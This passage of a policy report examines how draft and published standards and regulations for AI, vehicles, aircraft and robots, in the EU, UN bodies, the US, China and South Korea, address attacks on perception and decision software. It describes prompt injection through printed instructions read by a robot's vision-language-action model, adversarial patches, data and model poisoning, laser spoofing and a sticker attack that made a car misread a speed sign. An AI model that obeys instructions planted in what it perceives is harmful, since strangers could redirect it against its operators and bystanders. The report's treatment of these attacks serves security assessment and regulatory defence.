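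The draft first guides the maker through the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. It then sets out measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model, with separate clauses for each on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. A shorter clause deals with threats to generative AI. The draft then covers tests, including poisoning tests, adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

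The maker of the example robot would first record that parcels arrive from strangers and that the VLA can read. The maker would then identify prompt injection as a threat and choose a defence, such as masking text. Finally, it would test the defence and compare the result with its acceptance criteria.

The definitions fit a robot fairly well. Input data includes data that an AI system acquires directly, and the data a model uses in operation can include sensor data. Indirect prompt injection means embedding instructions in data that the system later processes. CEN and CENELEC give documents, web content and retrieved information as examples, but a photograph of a sign also clearly fits the definition.

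Adversarial patches fit the definitions in the CEN and CENELEC draft a little less clearly. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", such as artificial noise in an image, and a patch 18 centimetres square may not count as small. However, the draft also covers model evasion, which includes any attack, whatever its size, that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

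The acceptance criteria matter most, but they probably won't be detailed. They share a page with four other headings on testing and documentation, which leaves no room for separate pass marks for robots, medical scanners and recruitment software. They are more likely to be rules for how a maker should set its own pass mark. That would still improve on EN 304 223, because the maker would have to commit to a figure or comparable criterion, and an assessor could ask where it came from.

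The maker's assumptions about the attacker will also affect the result, and the draft has a clause on what the attacker knows. In the simulations in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, patches tuned without full access to the model worked less often than the one tuned with it, so a maker that assumed the attacker lacked full access would get a better result from the same robot. Full access is the safer assumption for a robot built on a VLA that anyone can download.

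Under the draft, makers can also replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible, because a defence designed for an image classifier may have no equivalent for a VLA. However, an assessor would have to judge the justification, which is difficult without experience of attacking robots.

The draft defines a "control" as something that limits the consequences of an attack and supports the system's continued operation at an acceptable level of risk, which suggests that the committee wasn't thinking mainly of machines that move. A web service under attack should usually keep running, but a robot that has begun to follow a stranger's instructions should usually stop. The robot's maker would have to put stopping under the draft's heading for responding to attacks.

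The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity. A flaw like UniPwn would fall under IEC 62443 or a similar standard, so a maker who wants to protect both the Bluetooth connection and the VLA has to use two standards.

### Where the draft stands in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for public enquiry in May 2026. National standards bodies then collected comments, with Lithuania's doing so from 15 May to 14 July. The outcome was not yet public in early December. The draft therefore gives no presumption of conformity, and its wording could change.

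A less controversial AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management for high-risk AI, has moved faster. On 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited it, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard of its kind.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted an exceptional procedure that could speed up the publication of AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, they can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18282, a national committee that had asked for physical trials or firmer pass marks would have to wait for a second edition, and robots controlled by VLAs might already be in many warehouses by then.

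Outsiders have also found it hard to follow how the committees reach their decisions. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What use is the draft if machinery is exempt?

Regulation 2026/1744 removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15 while the committee was still drafting the standard, but the finished standard could matter for robots in three ways.

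Once the Official Journal cites prEN 18282, the maker of a high-risk machine-learned system for detecting people could rely on it until machinery has its own AI standards. The Commission may also draw on prEN 18282 when it writes the new AI requirements for machinery, because those requirements have to reflect Article 15 of the AI Act. It could then add the missing physical conditions, such as requiring a machine to stop within the protective distance during an attack.

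The VLA that moves crates probably isn't high-risk, but CEN and CENELEC state that the standard can also apply to systems that aren't. A maker could follow it voluntarily and use the results as evidence under the Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts and in its risk assessment for the Cyber Resilience Act. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive under either law, but a maker that had ignored a published European standard on these attacks would find it harder to argue that it had kept up with the state of the art.

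Buyers may have the most direct use for the standard. A warehouse company could require in its purchase contract that the robot pass the standard's adversarial tests. It could also specify what the standard leaves open: signs and patches the maker hasn't seen, the lighting in the warehouse's own aisles, a maximum failure rate and an outside laboratory to run the trials. Such a contract would settle all four questions for the chosen attacks without any change in the law, but only large customers are likely to have the bargaining power and expertise to insist on it.

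### Guidance in ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, came out on 14 October 2026 after about four years of work. It aims "to provide information" that helps organisations understand, detect and mitigate attacks. A maker can follow this guidance, but it contains no requirements for a certification body to check.

The standard is useful because it names specific attacks. It covers at least a dozen, including poisoning, evasion and prompt injection, with about a page on each, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), an independent commentary. A maker writing a threat model under IEC 62443 could use it as a checklist, and an evaluator could ask why the model leaves out a listed attack. This might be the quickest way to make existing industrial assessments cover misleading signs, since it needs no change to IEC 62443.

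IsecT criticises the standard's emphasis on detection, pointing out that active responses depend on somebody noticing the attack, while passive, general-purpose controls don't. The example robot's safety scanner, for instance, stops the robot in front of a person whether or not anyone has noticed the sign that misled the VLA.

### The certificates that robot makers hold

ISO/IEC 42001 has been certifiable for several years, but it covers an organisation's management system, not a product. When BSI certified Accelleo, a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector, its auditors assessed governance, risk management and how the company runs projects (BSI, *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026). Such an audit can be useful because an auditor could ask a robot maker who is responsible for the security of the VLA and how the company decides that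 a new model is ready. But a maker with a good procedure for accepting risks could still use it to accept the risk that the robot obeys instructions on signs.

At least one robot maker holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The testing company SGS certified OrionStar Robotics, a Chinese maker of service robots, in July 2024. OrionStar (2024) called the certification the first in Asia and presented it as a mark of technological leadership. The certificate is evidence about how the company manages AI, but a restaurant that buys one of its robots can't tell from it how the robot would react to a misleading notice on the wall.

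ANYbotics (2026), a Swiss maker of inspection robots, announced its certification to ISO/IEC 27001 in February 2026. That is the older standard for managing information security, so a buyer is even less likely to learn anything about the robots' perception from the certificate.

No robot maker appears to have announced a certificate to EN 304 223. Certification to prEN 18282 would be premature while it is a draft, and its cover carries a warning that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. Buyers could easily get a different impression from the online standards shop iTeh, whose pages for both documents show sponsored listings for well-known certification companies under the heading "Get Certified".

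## How do rules for road vehicles and aircraft treat the same problem?

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the EU until a public authority has approved its cybersecurity. No authority does this for the example robot, whose maker can assess it alone. Like the robot, many cars steer using cameras and laser scanners whose signals a learned model interprets, so an attacker can try to deceive both in much the same ways.

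### A certificate for the maker and an approval for the car

The security approval comes from UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. By 2023, 58 parties to the underlying UN agreement were applying the regulation, according to *UN Regulation No. 155* (2023), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) has two stages. In the first, the carmaker must get a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find, rate and treat security risks from a model's development until the last car of that model is no longer in use. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

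The carmaker then applies for type approval, which covers a model of vehicle with a particular electronic architecture. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, reviews the documents and tests a real vehicle, concentrating on a sample of the high risks. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker has ignored any of the threats listed in Annex 5. After approval, the carmaker reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

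This is a much stronger outside check than any EU law imposes on an ordinary robot. But the authority tests whether the maker has implemented the measures it documented, and the regulation sets no pass mark for the tests. If the risk assessment leaves out misleading road signs, the authority has no measure against them to test.

### Satellites, magnets and road signs

Annex 5 lists about 30 groups of threats, most of which involve servers, updates, network connections and stored data. The table shows how the annex treats four attacks on perception and decision software.

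| Attack | Treatment in Annex 5 | Listed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite navigation signals | Named | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
| False laser echoes | Arguably covered | Controls on remote access, or measures against unauthorised access |
| Altered road sign or lane marking | Not mentioned | None |
| Tampered model from a supplier | Arguably covered, as software "engineered to enable an attack" | Good practice in development |

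A car can detect false satellite signals by checking their signatures, but only if the real satellites sign their signals. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, but the ordinary civilian GPS signal carries no signature. Even when signals are signed, an attacker can record genuine ones and rebroadcast them with a delay.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), SAE International, an engineering association, asked the UN working party to clarify this requirement. A few months later, SAE's expert warned that Annex 5 could restrict how makers design their vehicles, depending on how authorities read it (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2023). But if a listed remedy is irrelevant or insufficient, the regulation requires the maker to find another appropriate one, such as comparing the satellite position with data from the wheel sensors and cameras.

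The wording is less clear for laser scanners. One entry covers "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". A false laser pulse interferes with a sensor, but the entry belongs to a group about connectivity, and its remedy is to protect systems that have remote access. The committee was probably thinking of wireless keys and similar devices.

Another entry, on manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, fits better. Its example is a magnet placed near a gearbox sensor, a trick lorry drivers have used to falsify their recorded driving hours. The magnet changes the physical quantity that the sensor measures, as a false laser pulse does, without altering the software or breaking the sensor. An authority that wanted a carmaker to consider laser spoofing could rely on this example, although the listed remedy, preventing unauthorised access, would not stop a pulse fired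 from a bridge.

Annex 5 does contain a more promising defence against manipulation of sensors, which is to compare data from different sources. Nagata and colleagues used this approach to detect laser spoofing. The annex suggests it in an entry about people who tamper with a vehicle's monitoring records, and only as something that "could" help, so makers need not adopt it.

Annex 5 doesn't mention road signs, lane markings or learned models. The nearest entry concerns accepting information from an untrusted source, but it is listed under communication channels, and a car has no way to check who painted a sign. Coverage of these risks therefore depends on a general clause that requires the maker to consider "any other relevant risk".

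A carmaker would struggle to argue that altered signs are irrelevant. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of tape on an American speed limit sign, and the camera in an older Tesla read 35 as 85. The car's cruise control began to accelerate. Authorities may differ on whether carmakers must address this risk, but Regulation 155 sets out a process for settling such differences. Before granting its first approval, each authority must share its assessment methods and criteria with the others, who can object. If they can't agree, the UN working party decides on a common interpretation.

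### Rating a false obstacle

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a method. Most carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to this standard.

Suppose an attacker on a motorway bridge fires laser pulses at an approaching car. The car's scanner reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car brakes hard, and a lorry hits it from behind.

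The analyst starts with what needs protecting, here the car's correct detection of obstacles, and describes the damage if detection fails. Under the standard, the analyst rates the impact on safety, money, operation and privacy separately, as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A collision with a lorry at motorway speed could kill, so the safety impact is severe.

The next step is to estimate how difficult the attack is. One of the methods the standard suggests is to assign points for five kinds of difficulty, so a higher total means a less feasible attack. The ratings below are illustrative.

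| Difficulty | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | More than a week, up to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | Public information is enough | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

A total of 14 to 19 means medium feasibility. One of the standard's example formulas then combines impact *I* and feasibility *F* into a risk *R* from 1 to 5:

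R = 1 + I × F

A severe impact counts as 2 and medium feasibility as 1.5, so the risk is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. The maker can avoid the risk by dropping the feature, share it with another party such as an insurer, accept it, or reduce it. To reduce it, the maker could, for example, buy a scanner that varies the timing of its pulses, or have the car brake hard only when its radar also detects the obstacle.

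The risk value can change even when the car doesn't, because it depends on the analyst's guesses and on the tools attackers can get. If the analyst thinks the attacker needs up to six months, the time rating rises from 4 to 17 points and the total to 31. Feasibility is then very low, which counts as 0, and the risk falls to 1, the lowest possible value, even though the attack could still kill someone. If a ready-made spoofing device goes on sale that a merely proficient person can learn to use within a week, the total falls to 12 and the risk rises to 5.

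Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite (2021) conclude in *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach* that assurance has to continue throughout a vehicle's life because its operating environment includes "the ingenuity of human adversaries". A 2023 rating for laser spoofing might be badly out of date by 2026.

A quicker method in the same standard rates feasibility by the attacker's route. It rates attacks over the internet as highly feasible, attacks over a short-range link such as Bluetooth as less feasible, and attacks that require physical access as having very low feasibility. A laser on a bridge fits none of these routes because it uses no network and needs no access to the car. An analyst who files it under physical access as the closest match will underestimate its feasibility.

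### Snow on a sign, stickers on a sign

A car may fail to recognise a stop sign because snow covers half of it. Nothing in the car has broken, so the case falls under ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard for hazards caused by the limits of sensors and software. Engineers who follow the standard search for triggering conditions, such as snow, low sun or an unusual lorry, then improve the system or restrict where it operates until the remaining risk is acceptable.

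ISO 21448 doesn't cover stickers put on a road sign to fool a car's camera, because its scope excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers such attacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in safety-related vehicle functions. It adapts the existing safety standards to learned models, with guidance on choosing training data, measuring a model's errors and arguing that the remaining errors are tolerable. It doesn't replace the attacker analysis in ISO/SAE 21434.

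As written, then, the standards cover the stickers, but security analysts could easily miss them in practice, partly because their lists of what to protect tend to contain keys, files and messages, and the stickers alter none of these. Liu and colleagues propose a security goal that would catch the stickers. They call it state integrity, and it means that the machine's internal picture of the world should match the real world. An analyst can adopt this goal without any change to ISO/SAE 21434 by listing "the car's picture of the road" among the things to protect.

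A security team can add signatures and access controls by itself, but the defence against stickers is probably to train the perception system better or compare what it detects with a map, which is work for the perception engineers. Their evidence under ISO 21448 comes largely from ordinary driving, so they may have good reason to dismiss a pattern of dirt that would almost never occur by chance, unless the security team tells them that someone could make it on purpose. Regulation 155 helps a little by giving both standards as examples of what an authority's assessors should know.

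### What a safety case must argue

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, requires the maker to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics that the argument has to address, so a maker that leaves one out has to explain why.

UL 4600 requires a security plan and an argument that security weaknesses don't undermine the safety claims. It leaves the content of the plan to security standards such as ISO/SAE 21434 and sets no pass/fail criteria.

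For the laser on the bridge, the maker might claim that a false echo can't cause dangerous braking. It would need to support this with smaller claims that the car checks the scanner against its radar, that the two disagree when only one of them is under attack, and that the car responds to disagreement by slowing gently. Each claim needs evidence, such as track trials with a spoofing device. A critic can then challenge a specific step, for instance by asking what happens in fog if the radar is also unreliable.

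UL 4600 also requires measurements that show whether the argument still holds once the product is in use. Here the maker could count how often the scanner and radar disagree. A sudden cluster of disagreements under one bridge would justify an inspection. A safety case can still be persuasive but wrong, particularly if its author and its reviewer both overlook the same attack.

### The 2026 UN rules for driverless vehicles

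On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to governments on 30 July, and it will take effect in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

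One of the drafting group's chairs described the rules as relying more on the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules are consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, as the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. A carmaker looking for a list of attacks therefore still has to consult Annex 5 of that regulation, which does not mention road signs.

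Two general requirements in the draft of the global version might apply more broadly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, quotes the draft. An automated vehicle must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and its driving "shall not cause collisions". Both requirements apply regardless of why the vehicle went wrong. A careful human would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a vehicle that drives through has arguably failed the first requirement, even if an attacker put the stickers there.

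The Alliance objects to both, arguing that nobody has yet defined a measurable human benchmark and that no driving system can avoid causing every collision, given obscured sensors and the physics of braking. The first objection matters more for attacks that deceive a vehicle. An authority could use the human benchmark to criticise a vehicle after an attack, but could hardly use it to refuse approval beforehand without an agreed set of altered signs for testing and an agreed failure rate.

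Guidance on reporting may also help. An early version called for makers to report when an attacker had compromised a safety-relevant control unit, one of the small computers in a vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to have makers report any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit. A sticker could count as a threat even though it doesn't compromise the unit, which keeps working normally. The UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves, with final drafts due by January 2029.

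### Learned models in aircraft

Aircraft have had security rules for longer than cars have, but those rules cover what regulators call intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. The term includes malicious software but excludes physical attacks such as jamming. False markings painted on a landing site would probably not count as an electronic interaction.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a pilot or work alongside one, such as a system that finds the runway in camera images. The paper sets three security objectives. The applicant should identify the threats that machine learning introduces, including threats to the training data, document how it will deal with them, and verify that the countermeasures work. These threats include data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

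EASA names the attacks and expects a defence, with evidence that it works, which is more than Regulation 155 does for learned models, but it sets no limit on how often an attack may fool a runway detector. The paper is also guidance, and EASA only began turning it into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025. In the systems the paper covers, a pilot can still look out of the window and see whether the detector has located the runway correctly.

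Most small drones never go through this kind of design approval. In the EU, a light camera drone flown in the low-risk "open" category needs a CE marking and a class label but no design approval from EASA. *Banshee* describes using sound to deceive a commercial drone of this general kind, which is regulated more like a robot than an airliner.

### What robots could borrow

The most useful part of Regulation 155 for robots is probably its list of threats, because an authority must refuse approval if the maker skips one. A list for robots could include printed instructions, adversarial patches, spoken commands, false laser echoes and tampered demonstrations. Each entry would need a defence that works against it, unlike in the annex, which pairs some physical attacks with network remedies.

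The risk method applies to robots with almost no change. For the example robot, the impact would be low for an attack that creates a false obstacle and severe for one that hides a person from the safety scanner. The maker would rate the difficulty of both attacks by the same five measures.

Robots could also benefit from a recent British proposal about the companies that operate driverless vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the concern is that an operator may be able to send commands to a vehicle remotely, so somebody who breaks into the operator's computers could do the same. Regulation 155 makes carmakers manage the risks from their suppliers, but operators are customers, so this requirement doesn't cover them. Britain suggests that the carmaker should tell operators about the risks and the minimum protection their workstations need. A warehouse company that controls its robots through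 a fleet server is in the same position as these operators.

Type approval itself is harder to transfer, because no authority has the power to refuse a robot. But the United States and Canada do without it for vehicles. Makers there certify their own vehicles, and no agency has to verify them before sale. According to NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, authorities there can test a vehicle later if they suspect its certification was false, and can order a recall. Such a system works only if the requirements are specific enough for a test to show that the maker broke them.

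The variety of robots is a deeper obstacle. Cars all do roughly one job, on roads with standardised signs, and a carmaker can spread the cost of one approval over hundreds of thousands of vehicles. A robot maker may sell 200 of one arm model, with different grippers, to customers who use them for different tasks. But engineers on a panel summarised in *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) considered roads one of the most demanding settings for AI-driven machines, compared with controlled industrial sites. A warehouse operator can decide who enters and what hangs on the walls. So an approval limited to one robot, one kind of site and a short list of tasks might be easier to support with evidence than an approval for a driverless car.

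It would still lack a benchmark like the competent and careful driver. Most people can judge whether a driver should have stopped at a sign with stickers on it. It is less obvious what a competent warehouse worker would do about a sheet of paper on shelf 14 with an instruction to take the crate elsewhere. Some would follow the instruction, and in many warehouses they would be right.

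## What do the United States, China and South Korea require of robots?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can keep a new robot off the US market through its power over the robot's radio. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. New models of these robots can no longer get authorisation unless the Department of War, the US defence department, grants them conditional approval.

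China and South Korea are writing safety standards and guidelines for humanoid robots instead, and in October 2026 both were still working on them.

### Which robots are on the Covered List?

The Covered List began in 2021 with Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese makers of communications and surveillance equipment. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products: drones, then routers, then robots and power inverters. It can't do this on its own initiative and has to follow determinations by national security agencies (FCC, 2026). A group of agencies convened by the White House made the determination on robots.

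Cooley (2026), a law firm, sets out the definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that

- can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- operates at a distance from its human operator, following commands, sensor data or both;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station;
- contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and control software.

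The example robot meets all four conditions, as do most humanoids and four-legged robots and many robot vacuums. Intertek's *FCC Expands the Covered List for Foreign-Produced Robotic Devices* (2026) lists two main exclusions, for medical devices and for fixed robots in industrial or medical use. The rule therefore doesn't cover a KUKA or Techman arm bolted to a factory floor. The same arm on a mobile base is probably covered, because Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* includes arms with mobile bases among the covered machines.

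The definition also names "AI or machine-learning model weights" as covered software, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*. IEC 62443 and the consumer standards are less explicit about learned models. But the weights matter only for deciding whether a robot is on the list, and the definition sets no requirement for how the model should behave.

According to Intertek, a robot counts as foreign-produced if it isn't a "domestic end product" under US procurement rules. Broadly, those rules require manufacture in the United States and, for many products, a minimum share of domestic parts by cost. The company's nationality doesn't matter. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says the prohibition is widely understood to target China, although its text doesn't single out any country. A German or South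 Korean robot needs conditional approval just as a Chinese one does.

### Models already on sale

The rule applies only to new models. Owners can keep using their robots, and shops can keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July. Unitree models affected by UniPwn can therefore stay on the American market if they already had authorisation. The rule doesn't affect purchases by the federal government.

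The FCC's rules restrict changes to an authorised device once its category is on the list. Without an exception, the robots already in American homes and warehouses would have become less secure every year. The FCC therefore waived the restriction until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware changes that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". A fix for a Bluetooth flaw clearly qualifies, and a retrained model that no longer obeys printed notes most likely would too. It is less clear whether the waiver covers a new model that only makes the robot pack crates faster, though a maker that shipped both improvements in one update could reasonably argue that it does.

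Hardware changes are more difficult because, as Morrison Foerster points out, any new variant of an authorised device needs a new authorisation. If the maker of a foreign-built robot replaced its navigation scanner with a newer type that is harder to spoof, the robot could become a new variant, and the maker would then need conditional approval or a waiver to sell it. The old version, which is easier to spoof, could stay on sale without either.

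In October 2026 the FCC granted its first waiver allowing hardware changes to an already authorised robot, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the waiver went to Intel for foreign-made factory robots. Permanent rules on changes to older models are still pending.

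### What does conditional approval examine?

The maker of a foreign-built robot can apply to the Department of War until 1 January 2028. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) summarises what the application must contain:

- who owns the company;
- a bill of materials, meaning a list of the robot's parts;
- the supply chain;
- information about the software and firmware;
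- a plan for manufacturing in the United States.

On the last item, Wiley describes a commitment to move production of the robot to the United States as a condition of approval. Vacuum Wars, a product review site, reports that applicants also have to provide quarterly progress updates.

These published descriptions include no requirement to test a robot. The department may ask for more information, and its engineers could use that power to examine the software closely or request a sample. The disclosures themselves could also be useful. If the maker of the example robot had to state where its VLA came from, a reviewer might notice that the maker had downloaded the weights from an unknown source. But a parts list and a description of the software would not show how often the robot follows instructions written on a sheet of paper on shelf 14.

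The first approvals for robots came on 9 September 2026. The FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Routers and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) lists four "robotic platforms" from Husqvarna, a Swedish company known for its robotic lawnmowers. No others appear to have followed by early December. The notice gives the model names and a start date but no software version, test report or reason for the decision, so an outsider can't tell what the department looked at. The approvals came six weeks after the rule took effect, which would be fast for hands-on security testing of four models, though not impossible.

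A similar process for drone makers earlier in the year was no more transparent. The FCC had not published details of the applications when the first drone approvals appeared in March, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026), another Wiley alert.

The Husqvarna approvals have no end date, but the router approvals in the same notice expire in March 2028. For drones, the FCC says an open-ended approval depends on the maker keeping to its plan for American production and on "updated vetting of the products", but it doesn't say what the vetting involves. If a robot's maker replaced the AI model every few weeks, it would matter a good deal whether anyone checked the new models.

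Conditional approval does well on only the last of the four questions for a scheme, because a government department reviews the application. No published requirement names attacks through cameras or microphones, calls for a defence against them or sets a pass mark. Buyers could still get the wrong impression, because the FCC treats each approval as a finding that the product poses no national security risk, and a salesman could accurately quote that finding to a warehouse company worried about signs that mislead robots.

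An American-built robot doesn't go through even this review. It needs the ordinary FCC authorisation, which mainly covers radio emissions, and the voluntary Cyber Trust Mark does not yet appear on products for sale.

### The case for judging robots by where they are made

The agencies gave cybersecurity and dependence on foreign supply chains as their main reasons for listing robots. The determination, which the FCC quotes in *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), warns that networked robots are open to attacks that "manipulate the data and physical operation" of the machine. It also warns that hostile parties could take control of the robots remotely or use their data to spy on Americans.

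There is a good argument for a rule based on origin, which is that security certificates largely don't cover attacks by the maker. The update checks in IEC 62443 are no protection if the maker sends a malicious update, perhaps because its government has ordered it to. Testing doesn't help much either, because the maker can replace the tested version the next day, and no test can establish what a government will demand in five years. If officials believe this danger is serious, it makes sense for them to ask who can change the robot's software rather than how secure the present version is.

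The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the rule, says the United States acted before foreign robots were as deeply embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment had become in communications networks. It argues that waiting for proof of sabotage could mean having to replace thousands of machines. The foundation also welcomes a "protected commercial market" in which American manufacturers can compete.

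### What the place of production leaves out

Origin is a better guide to some attacks than to others.

| Attack | Does it matter where the robot was made? |
|---|---|
| The maker sends a malicious update on a government's orders | Often, but control over updates matters more |
| A supplier hides something in a component | To some extent, since American-built robots can contain foreign parts |
| A stranger exploits a flaw like UniPwn | Only if foreign makers are more careless |
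| Somebody tampers with public training recordings | No, because makers everywhere can download them |
| Somebody puts up a misleading sign or patch | No |

Even for malicious updates, where a robot is made is a rough guide to who controls it. The FCC emphasises that the new entry identifies equipment "by place of production, not by entity". The entry wouldn't stop a company under a foreign government's influence from building robots in Ohio and sending their updates from abroad, though other rules might. The Department of War asks about ownership only when the robot is foreign-made.

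A model's weights have no place of production in the ordinary sense. If an American company built a robot that otherwise qualified as a domestic product, using a VLA downloaded free from a Chinese company probably wouldn't change that, because the download adds nothing to the cost of foreign parts. Since 13 October the FCC has refused authorisation to some devices that contain chips from companies on the Covered List, wherever the devices were made, but that restriction applies to hardware.

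The agencies' own evidence also only partly supports the rule. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the determination relies most notably on an incident in which somebody remotely accessed as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes. This closely resembles the DJI Romo case, although those vacuums were spread over 24 countries. In that case, one owner could access other people's vacuums because DJI's servers failed to check which customer owned which robot. An American company could make the same mistake with robots built in the United States, and the rule would not require anyone to check for it. The incident does, however, show how much a maker can see and do through its own servers, which is what worries the agencies.

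The rule may reduce the risk of sabotage by a foreign maker, but it does almost nothing to stop strangers from deceiving a robot's sensors. The foundation hopes that American makers will compete to build secure robots, but customers can't choose the more secure robots unless they can tell which ones they are, and the rule provides no test results for them to compare.

### China's standards for humanoid robots

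China is developing guidelines and national standards for humanoids at the same time, while the government and companies collect data from trials, according to ETNews (2026), a South Korean technology newspaper. The work includes separate safety standards for general, industrial, household and public service robots. Leading makers, including UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are taking part alongside research and testing institutes.

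Dividing the standards by field could help with security. A factory operator decides who comes near the robot, but a humanoid in a railway station encounters thousands of strangers, any of whom could try to manipulate it by holding up a sign or speaking to it. A standard for public service robots could reasonably require more resistance to such attacks than one for factory robots.

ETNews describes these as safety standards and mentions no requirements on cybersecurity or deceptive images, but its account is only a few sentences long, so the drafts may still include them. Once the standards are published, buyers can check the code to see whether they are compulsory. Chinese national standards marked GB are mandatory, while those marked GB/T are recommendations.

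The makers bring useful experience. Unitree's engineers know how humanoids fail, and since UniPwn they also have first-hand experience of a security flaw that affected several models. But companies have an interest in tests that their current products can pass. The same is true of the ISO committees, where makers and their suppliers also sit.

Meeting a Chinese standard would not get a humanoid robot into the United States. Even if the robot passed a demanding test of resistance to misleading signs, it would still be foreign-produced, and its maker would still need a plan for American production.

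### South Korea's guideline for humanoids

The South Korean government plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027 and about 5,000 in total by 2030. These include 250 Korean-made humanoids in 2027, rising to 1,080 by 2030, which will go to universities, national research institutes and similar bodies. Most Korean humanoid makers have little experience of mass production and have no international safety standard to follow.

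In October 2026, ETNews reported that the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement and other organisations had begun work on a guideline and test criteria for the safety and performance of humanoid robots. They were reviewing a draft with the relevant ministries and planned to settle the details after trials with real robots and comments from industry.

The guideline has to deal with a conflict between Korean workplace safety law, which requires protective measures such as fences around industrial robots, and the use of humanoids, which are supposed to walk among people. Some companies run their trials under regulatory exemptions, while others devise their own protective measures, which can mean redesigning the workspace.

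ETNews lists the hazards that make humanoids harder to regulate than fixed arms: weight, walking speed, the power of the joints, falls, contact with people, dropped objects and misjudgements by the AI. Misjudgements are the closest of these to attacks on perception. Poor lighting or an adversarial patch could make a humanoid mistake a person for a coat stand, but tests in ordinary scenes would cover only the lighting. The ETNews report doesn't mention cybersecurity, though the guideline could still cover it.

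Work began this year on a safety certification centre for humanoids in Daegu, which is due for completion in 2030. The Korean industry expects a dedicated international standard around 2029 at the earliest, somewhat later than the mid-2028 date that ISO's timetable implies. The first publicly funded humanoids will arrive well before the centre or the standard is ready.

The purchase plan lets the government require security tests without waiting for a standard. It could write them into the contracts, including trials with printed instructions and false sensor signals. The universities and research institutes that receive the first 250 humanoids could run those trials themselves and find any weaknesses before the larger deliveries later in the decade.

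## Can a test show that a robot resists attacks on its perception and decisions?

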